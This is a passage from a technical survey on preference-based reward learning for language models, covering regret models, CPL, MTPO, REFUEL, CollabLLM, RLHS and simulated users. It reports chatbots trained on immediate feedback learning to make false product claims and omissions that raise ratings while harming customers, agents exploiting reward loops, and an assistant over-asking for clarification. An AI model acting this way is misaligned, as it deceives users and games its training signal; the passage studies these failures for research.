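A much larger gap appeared in the first batch of data, which contained 1,437 of the comparisons. Trained on that batch alone, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. Both clips in each pair had the same number of moves before any ending, so fitting the partial-return model could not establish whether an extra move cost money or earned it. To help that model, Knox and colleagues collected a second batch that included some clips that ended early. Removing only those clips brought the partial-return model's score back to −12.7. This failure is another case of the undetermined constant, so it reflects which clips the dataset included more than how people judge.

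The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true reward. The two models did not differ significantly on this test, which is the closest the study comes to measuring transfer. Both had a large advantage over most reward models because the reward was a weighted sum of six known features, so only the weights had to be learned. Weights learned for features such as coins and sheep also apply to any other map with those features.

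The game was a fairly demanding test of the regret model because the researchers designed it so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route. However, everyone in the study knew the reward and was told to maximise it. The results therefore show how people use a known reward to choose between very short clips of a game in which the result of each move is certain. They don't show how people compare behaviour when they have to rely on their own values or lack the expertise to recognise a good decision.

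### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, most reward models rest on a wrong assumption, yet many of them work well. Part of the explanation comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Both models of choice have the form

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\xi_1} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\xi_2} g(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

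and the algorithm fits $g$ to the data. If people go by partial return, $g$ is the reward. If they go by regret, the same code learns the optimal advantage $A^*$, and the developer then uses it as a reward.

Using estimated advantages as the reward does no harm in the training environment if the estimate is exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative advantages, so an agent gets the highest possible return from any state, 0, by always taking the best action, whatever the discount factor. Learning may also be faster, because the score for each action already includes its long-term consequences. In a test on 100 small grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with estimated advantages than with the true reward.

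Small errors in estimated advantages can matter when an agent can return to states it has already visited. If the estimates along some loop add up to more than 0, an agent that doesn't discount gets the highest total by repeating the loop forever. If they add up to less than 0 on every loop, the agent will always end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state and does no further training. The two differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those, whether the highest loop total was above or below 0 correctly predicted which agent did better. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 from then on, brought the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to 0.

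The danger is greater when the dynamics change. Suppose action $a$ gives no immediate reward but leads to a state M, from which the agent continues to a reward of 1, while action $b$ ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of $a$ is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and the value of $b$ is 0.5. The optimal advantages are $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ for $a$ and $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$ for $b$. Continuing is the only action available in M, so its advantage is also 0. Now suppose the dynamics change so that M no longer leads to any reward.

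| Reward used for training | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Agent picks | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, M leads to the prize | 0.9 | 0.5 | $a$ | 0.9 |
| Advantages, M leads to the prize | 0 | −0.4 | $a$ | 0.9 |
| True reward, M leads to nothing | 0 | 0.5 | $b$ | 0.5 |
| Advantages, M leads to nothing | 0 | −0.4 | $a$ | 0 |

An agent retrained on the advantages still picks $a$ and loses 0.5, because $b$'s advantage of −0.4 includes the value of a prize that no longer exists. AIRL's action-dependent rewards failed in the changed maze for the same reason.

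Assuming the regret model from the start avoids this mistake but doesn't guarantee the right reward. Let the prize be worth $p$ and the ending after $b$ be worth $q$. Comparisons of $a$ and $b$ then determine only that $0.9p - q = 0.4$. A prize of 1 and an ending worth 0.5 satisfy this equation, but so do a prize of 0.2 and an ending worth −0.22. With the second pair, the agent should avoid $b$ once the prize has gone. A third action known to end the episode with exactly 0 would determine both values, because its advantage of −0.9 would give $p = 1$ and therefore $q = 0.5$.

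### Scores for single replies

Tuning a chatbot on scores for single replies amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, which Knox and colleagues call an unexplained decision for conversations of many turns. If the scores were rewards, a good policy would have to maximize their sum over the conversation. Comparisons of single replies don't help to choose a better value of $\gamma$, because a clip with one action has the same partial return whatever the discount factor.

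The regret model can justify the same procedure, much like the earlier case of raters who foresee a reply's consequences, but the scores now estimate $A^*$ rather than $Q$. The developer then doesn't need a discount factor, and the code stays the same. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why tuning on single replies has worked so well.

This is a reinterpretation, and the 2023 paper does not test it on a language model. For it to hold, raters would have to judge each reply as if the chatbot would respond perfectly from then on. Even then, the scores could become wrong when users change, as the −0.4 did.

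Adding up the scores over several turns would be risky too. Comparisons of replies to the same prompt don't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's scores, and an agent trained on the total could learn to prolong conversations or cut them short because of these constants.

Knox and colleagues suggest that developers might still want a true reward for conversations because it may generalise better when the dynamics change and would let a model learn from long-term outcomes. They recommend using the regret model to learn one. This is computationally difficult because each update to the reward changes the optimal advantages, so the algorithm has to estimate them again. Seventy policies prepared in advance were enough for a delivery van, but no comparable shortcut exists for open-ended conversation.

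### Learning the policy without a reward

A developer who only needs a policy for the present environment can skip the reward altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from an agent with an entropy bonus, weighted by $\alpha$. As with AIRL's expert, the logarithm of its policy gives the optimal advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

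Substituting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy. For a preferred clip $\xi^+$ and a rejected clip $\xi^-$,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\xi^+}\gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{\xi^-}\gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

Training raises the probability of the actions in preferred clips relative to those in rejected clips. This method, CPL, needs no reward model, value estimates or trial and error in the environment. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which also removes the undetermined constant. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model.

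In the example with the prize, raters who follow the regret model prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%. CPL learns a policy that chooses $a$ 60% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\alpha = 0.1$.

On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images as input, CPL matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast and using a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it outperformed them on five of six tasks. With limited data, however, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has rated, so in practice CPL needs an extra term that keeps the policy close to the data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL and gives the same two reasons for avoiding a reward model: partial return describes people's preferences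 poorly, and the reinforcement learning step is computationally difficult.

Like a copied policy, CPL's policy still chooses $a$ if M stops leading to the prize, and the developer has to collect new comparisons.

### Teaching people to judge one way

Researchers can try to influence people to choose as a given preference model predicts, rather than look for the model that fits people best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three kinds of intervention in the delivery game: displaying each clip's partial return or regret next to it, teaching people to calculate one of the two, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

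| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention/control) | Significant shift towards target | Better policies from learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
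| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, but small | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | No | Yes |
| Question, game with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Question, game with random tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | No | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training people is more practical, but only the partial-return training carried over to a new game, in which a spaceship has to reach Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and the people trained on regret did report more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve results, because untrained people in the new game already followed the regret model more closely than trained people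 followed the partial-return model. This supports the findings of the first delivery study.

In the game where tunnels drop the van at a random exit, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people's preferences towards change in expected return. The question instead moved their preferences significantly towards regret. A developer can't assume a question has the effect its wording suggests without testing it.

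The groups of nine or ten people are too small to support firm conclusions. The significance tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, although one person contributed dozens, so a few unusual participants could account for some of the differences. The researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs. In one case the learned reward improved even though people's choices had not moved towards the target, which is hard to explain if the intervention worked as intended.

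If the effects hold up, the best question to ask people depends on how the developer will use the answers. Judgements by regret suit training a policy for a fixed environment, while judgements by partial return contain more of the information needed for a reward that still works after the environment changes. In a lottery, for example, judgements by partial return would show that winning is better than losing, and judgements by regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds.

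All these participants knew the reward, had practised the game and could see the whole map. People who rate a chatbot's replies usually can't see what each reply leads to. If they are asked which reply reflects better decision-making before the outcome is known, they have to guess the consequences.

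## Judging a reply by the conversation and consequences that follow

Raters who compare two replies have less to guess if they can see what each reply leads to. Developers can let the conversation continue after each reply before asking raters to compare them.

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't mention punctuation. Half of such users want it kept and half want it removed. An assistant that guesses is right half the time, and 60% of the users who get the wrong version have it corrected, so $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 80\%$ end up with what they wanted. If the assistant asks first and every user answers, 95% end up with the right function. Even after subtracting 0.05 for the extra turn, asking scores 0.90 and guessing 0.80. But a rater who sees only the first reply is comparing working code with no code, and will probably choose the code.

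Asking isn't always better than guessing. If 90% of users want punctuation removed, guessing is worth $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. The best choice depends on what users want and how they respond, and comparing single replies doesn't show either.

### Comparing whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that judging turns one at a time can introduce harmful biases, because the quality of a turn depends on what comes later. For example, a car dealer's high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a good strategy. Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimisation (MTPO), therefore learns only from preferences between two complete conversations that start from the same prompt.

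MTPO doesn't assume that every conversation has a score. It uses a model of the probability $\mathcal{P}$ that one conversation is better than another, and looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, which means here that no other policy beats it more than half the time. Training repeats four steps.

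1. The current policy holds two conversations with a simulated partner, starting from the same prompt.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs, estimates the probability that one conversation is better than the other.
3. A second network learns to predict this result from the conversation so far, which gives each turn an advantage.
4. The policy makes turns with a positive advantage more likely and pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

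In the idealised version, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\, \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta Q(x,y)},$$

where $\mu$ is the starting model, $\alpha$ sets the penalty and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $Q(x,y)$ is the probability that a conversation in which the policy gives reply $y$ at point $x$ will beat one of its ordinary conversations, minus the expected penalty. Shani and colleagues prove that this version converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, and that the bound on the remaining distance halves when the number of iterations doubles.

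MTPO was tested on a task in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. Students differ in how they like to learn, and the teacher has to find out what suits each one. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preference labels. The single-turn baseline learned from comparisons of two replies, judged by their likely effect on the conversation. A second baseline fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to preferences between whole conversations.

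| Comparison | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation reward beats single-turn reward | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO beats single-turn reward | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO beats whole-conversation reward | 71% | 86% |

The MTPO rows are for its best variant, which compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the starting model. Another baseline is close to having a rater who sees the consequences. The judge read how the conversation continued after each of two replies, and training then used those judgements one turn at a time. The same MTPO variant beat this baseline 63% of the time, according to a smaller judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that such judgements become biased as training changes the policy, because the teacher then continues the conversation differently.

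In a second task, a car dealer tries to get the highest price. MTPO trained on preference data scored 58.6, about the same as an agent trained directly on the sale prices (58.4). An agent trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same preference data scored 53.2. The experiments used small models talking to other models, and despite the paper's title, no person supplied a preference or took part in a conversation.

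### Two continuations from the same turn

*Regressing the Relative Future* treats the user's replies as the transition dynamics. Its algorithm, REFUEL, does not need the second network.

1. The current policy talks to a simulated user until the conversation ends.
2. The algorithm picks a turn at random, returns to it, has the policy write a different reply and continues that version to the end as well.
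3. An existing reward model scores both complete conversations. The difference between the two scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in action-value between the two replies.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy until the change in its preference between the replies matches that difference.

For replies $y$ and $y'$ at point $s$, which lead to conversations $c$ and $c'$, step 4 minimises

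$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - \big[r(c) - r(c')\big]\right)^2.$$

Suppose the policy was equally likely to write either reply, $\eta = 1$, and the conversation with the first reply scores 0.4 higher than the other. The loss is zero when the policy favours the first reply by 60 to 40.

Developers often train on recorded conversations instead and adjust only the last reply. The model then learns to continue another model's conversations, but when deployed it has to continue its own. *Regressing the Relative Future* calls this mismatch covariate shift. Its experiments separate the effect of training on the model's own conversations from the effect of training on every turn. The figures below are win rates against the starting model, Llama-3-8B, as judged by GPT-4. The first three rows use REBEL, a single-turn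 method with the same kind of loss.

| Earlier turns come from | Turns trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | Last | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Recorded conversations | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The model's own conversations | Last | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The model's own conversations (REFUEL, first round) | Any | 54.6% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
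| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | None | 70.4% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

Both changes improve results in later turns but make them somewhat worse in the first. With 500 conversations per test, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. REFUEL's lead of 1.6 points over the third row at turn 5 could therefore be chance, but its lead of 11 points over the first row is very unlikely to be. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did better on average, although REFUEL overtook it from the fourth turn on. Llama-3.1-70B also played the user in both training and testing, so these figures don't show how well REFUEL would do with other users.

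### Scoring a reply by simulated continuations

REFUEL takes its scores from a general-purpose reward model. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a conversation by whether the user reached their goal and how much effort it took. They define the multiturn-aware reward of a reply as

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\big],$$

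where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply $m_j$, $t^f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. In the terms used earlier, this is the reply's action-value with a discount factor of 1 and a single reward at the end. That reward, $R^*$, adds a measure of task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty of at most 1 for its length.

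To train the assistant, Wu and colleagues have it write candidate replies. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays a user whose goal the assistant can't see, and continues the conversation for up to $w$ turns after each candidate. Each candidate's score is the average of $R^*$ over its continuations. The assistant can then learn by imitating the best candidates, by using the scores as rewards for proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm), or by using pairs of better and worse replies for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model.

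One of their cases resembles the punctuation example. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that converts the text to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user wanted, and its final version is still wrong after corrections. The trained model asks about these choices first and ends with code that passes every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the untrained model's first code above the trained model's question. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question, especially when the simulation ran for two or three more turns.

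Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to ask questions.

| Task | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM (DPO, with new conversations during training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: share of programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

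The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative and equals 2 to 4 points on these tasks. Ratings of interactivity rose much more (from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents), but the training reward included a similar rating. On document editing, scores that accounted for later turns generally led to better results than scores for the immediate reply alone. Wu and colleagues recommend looking two turns ahead to balance quality against the computation required.

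The trained model also sometimes asked for clarification when the question was already clear. On a question-answering test it hadn't trained for, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. With CollabLLM, 57% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% for the untrained model. People using CollabLLM also finished 10.4% sooner than those using the untrained model and 15.6% sooner than those using the prompted one. According to the paper, user satisfaction rose by 17.6%. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

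This is useful evidence that training on simulated continuations can help real people. However, the participants rated their documents right after finishing them. That is reasonable for a document, which they could read and judge immediately, but someone who has just received advice on what to buy can only predict how well the purchase will turn out.

### Why forecasts reward false hopes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study what happens when those predictions become the training signal. In their model, a user talks to an assistant until time $k$ and then acts. Let $EU(s_k, z_k)$ be the total discounted reward that the user can expect if the world is in state $s_k$ and the user acts on their state of mind $z_k$. The difference between a prediction and a result lies in who supplies the state of the world:

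$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(\cdot \mid z_k)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k)\big], \qquad \overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^W}\big[EU(s_k, z_k)\big].$$

The first formula is the foresight value, which averages over $b$, the user's beliefs after the conversation. The second is the hindsight value, which averages over $P^W$, a separate world model's predictions of outcomes. The conversation influences what the user does in both formulas, but it influences how good the result seems only in the first.

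Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A purchase that meets the requirement at the lowest price is worth 1, one that fails it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says that no set has 8K, the customer leaves, and both the foresight value and the hindsight value are 0. If it falsely says that one does, the customer buys that set, and the foresight value is 1 but the hindsight value is −1. The lie therefore scores 1 point more than the truth when training uses the customer's forecast, and 1 point less when it uses the outcome.

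Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) shows evaluators an outcome simulated by a world model before asking for their judgement. This removes the incentive to raise hopes as long as the simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, which developers can ensure by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model doesn't have to be accurate. If it wrongly gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the sale has an expected reward of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so the chatbot still does better by being honest.

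But a larger error could give the chatbot a reason to lie again. If the world model puts the chance at 60%, the sale is worth +0.2, so the chatbot would gain by saying whatever makes the customer buy. It can't raise its score by changing the world model's estimates, but it can by steering customers towards products that the world model overrates.

The simulation also has to run long enough. For an evaluator who follows the Boltzmann model of choice, Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in return between two outcomes by at most

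$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the possible error after 50 steps is only 0.05. With 0.99 per day, it is still about 65 after 42 days, so the guarantee says very little about slow outcomes unless the simulation covers most of the period that matters.

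### Training chatbots with hindsight

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to give advice in three settings: shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case offers three options, each with a price and eight features that may be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees the full list, while the user has to ask. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as user, judge and world model.

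1. The simulated user consults two chatbots about the same kind of choice and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. In the hindsight version, the world model then reveals the outcome. "Partial hindsight" covers only the chosen option, for example whether the television has 8K, and "oracle hindsight" gives full information.
3. The judge says which chatbot gave the more satisfactory service. In the comparison version, called RLHF in the paper, the judge decides without step 2.
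4. PPO or DPO trains the chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons per setting.

True utility follows the television example, except that a customer who overpays for a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. In the shopping setting, Llama-2-7B gave these results, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction, PPO | True utility, PPO | Satisfaction, DPO | True utility, DPO |
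|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced chatbots with nearly perfect ratings, but their customers would have been better off buying nothing. Satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, and the gap between them was larger with PPO than with DPO. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback improved true utility.

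Training on shopping alone also affected how truthful Llama-3-8B was outside shopping. Its average score on a set of hallucination tests was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Partial hindsight still rewards some omissions. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at \$950 and \$770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the \$950 one. The customer bought it, for a true utility of $770/950 = 0.81$. A judge who learns that this dishwasher meets the requirement, but not that a cheaper one does too, has no reason to mark the chatbot down.

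### The study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half of the participants talked to a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half to one trained on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. Everyone rated the service after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers then chose to keep or return the product, and Liang and colleagues used these choices to measure how often people regretted their decision.

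| Measure | RLHF (immediate feedback) | RLHS (partial hindsight) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference of 0.05 in immediate ratings could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. A company that collected only those ratings would conclude that the chatbots were equally good, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the hindsight-trained chatbot, presumably because its customers had accurate information and could tell how well they had done.

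The human results agree with the simulation on the main point, but the study tested only two chatbots, both small by current standards. The incentive to mislead comes from the feedback, not the model's size, so there is no obvious reason for it to disappear in larger models. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models become more accurate, but they didn't test whether a more capable chatbot might also get better at finding the world model's mistakes.

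The chatbots' replies were written in advance, and participants chose from a short menu of questions. This made the conditions comparable, but participants could not ask follow-up questions that might have exposed a false claim. The regret rate of 0.64 may therefore be higher than it would be in free conversation.

Each participant made one purchase decision, and its result was available immediately. With only one decision, it is easy to tell which decision caused the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to what the user does.

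The judge and the simulated outcomes could also be wrong. To check the judge, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B's preference in all ten. To check the world model, they replaced it with the much weaker Llama-2-7B. True utility after PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 for immediate feedback. Both results are reassuring for shopping, where the outcome can be looked up in a product list. Predicting whether a course will lead to a job is much harder, and a developer may have to wait for the actual outcome.

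### Simulated users and real ones

All of these methods depend on a model that simulates the user, and real users may behave differently. In the punctuation example, every user answered the assistant's question. If a quarter of real users ignore it and leave, asking is worth only $0.75 \times 0.95 - 0.05 \approx 0.66$, and the assistant should guess. The users' goals are the same, but the transition dynamics have changed.

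Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that an agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered names and order numbers, put up with the agent's mistakes and never became really frustrated. For search, *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8, and that its queries almost never retrieved the passages that real users' queries did.

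Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters for training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same reward, based on two judges' scores for the whole conversation, and changed only the simulated user. Some simulators were a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows results on WildBench, a test made from other WildChat conversations.

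| Simulated user during training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model with a real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model with an assigned personality | 61.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% |

WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because both come from the same collection, so a study with 283 people is the more important test. Participants preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing user to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points), although training had raised its reward with that simulated user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of the time against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing user.

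Using a stronger role-playing model helped only slightly. On WildBench, replacing the 14-billion-parameter model that played the assigned personalities with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the win rate from 61.3% to 63.3%. The same increase in size raised the fine-tuned simulator's win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the user reacts.

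CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing user, yet it helped people with their writing. The two studies used different models, rewards and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. The results may differ because CollabLLM's participants had to stay for at least eight turns, which made them more like a patient simulated user than someone who can leave after an unnecessary question.

Transfer can also work when the user only has to supply a specific piece of information. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes an agent that searches for objects and asks the user which one they mean. It succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with a human user and in 29 with a simulated one, although the human's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's 30.2. The few extra failures came mainly from answers that didn't distinguish the target from similar objects.

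Testing an assistant with simulators it hasn't trained on is cheaper than recruiting people. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still did well with role-playing users. This matched the results with people, so they suggest such tests as a practical substitute. *MIMESIS* (2026) used nine different language models as test users. Replacing GPT-5.5 with a learned simulator during training raised the agent's average score from 26.1 to 29.5, and the score improved with every test user. But all nine models could share habits that people don't have.

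If real users differ from the simulated ones, a developer can still apply a score for a complete conversation, such as $R^*$, to new conversations with real users, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of how users will react. A multiturn-aware reward is an action-value that includes the simulated user's reactions, so it would have to be estimated again. In the punctuation example, asking would keep its old value of 0.90 until someone reran the simulation with users who sometimes leave.

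Fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations reduces the gap, but the data reflect the assistants those users were talking to. The simulator was fine-tuned on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which involve only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People may respond differently to an assistant that asks more questions, so developers would need new conversations after each major change to the assistant to check that the simulator still matches real users.

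## Step rewards from trained critics and process reward models

Simulating a few continuations of each reply is practical in a five-turn conversation, but the computation required grows quickly when a task takes dozens of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game that researchers often use to train language-model agents, the agent does household tasks by typing commands such as "go to shelf 1". Heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet may take up to 30 commands, and the agent gets a single score at the end.

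Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm for language models, runs the same task several times and gives every action in a run the same advantage, based on how that run's score compares with the group's average. If half of the runs succeed, every action in a successful run gets an advantage of +1, even a trip to the wrong room. These errors average out with enough runs, but each run takes time and computation.

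### Return decomposition

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed predicting the final return from every prefix of a trajectory (the part up to a given step) and rewarding the agent for each change in the prediction. Let $p_t$ be the prediction after $t$ actions, and let $p_T$ be the actual outcome. Each step reward is $r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$, and the step rewards add up to

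$$(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_T - p_{T-1}) = p_T - p_0.$$

Each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This is a telescoping sum.

Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.4 at the start. The first action raises it to 0.7, the second lowers it to 0.2, and after the third the task succeeds. The step rewards are +0.3, −0.5 and +0.8, which sum to 0.6, or $1 - 0.4$. If the task had failed, the last reward would have been −0.2 and the sum −0.4.

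RUDDER is designed to speed up learning when rewards arrive late. Many algorithms update the value of each step from the value of the next one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates these algorithms need to correct an error can grow exponentially with the delay. If the step rewards equal the changes in the true action-value, the expected future reward after any action is zero, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward.

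RUDDER makes its predictions with a recurrent neural network that processes the trajectory one step at a time. Consecutive predictions contain similar errors about the future, which partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. On Atari games, RUDDER improved the scores of an agent trained with PPO, most clearly in games with delayed rewards. Researchers have since tried other ways of dividing up the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists one method that fits step rewards whose sum matches the return, and another that spreads the return evenly over all steps.

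### When the best policy stays the same

Rewarding changes in the prediction is potential-based shaping with the prediction as the potential and no discounting, so the best policy stays the same even if every intermediate prediction is wrong. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove more generally that redistributing the reward doesn't change the optimal policies if every trajectory keeps the same total return.

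This protection disappears if training replaces the actual outcome with the predictor's last estimate, because the agent can then raise its total by making the final state look successful. The same happens if training rewards progress without penalising setbacks. In the example, the total would then be 1.1, and an agent that could move back and forth between the states at 0.2 and 0.7 would gain another 0.5 on every round trip. Using the predictions themselves as rewards, instead of their changes, is no better, since an agent that waited in the state at 0.7 would receive 0.7 at every step.

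Even a correct sum leaves a practical problem. If every action gets credit for all the changes that follow it, luck in later steps makes the credit very noisy. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) reduces the noise by giving later changes less weight:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

| $\lambda$ | Credit for action 1 | Credit for action 2 | Credit for action 3 |
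|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

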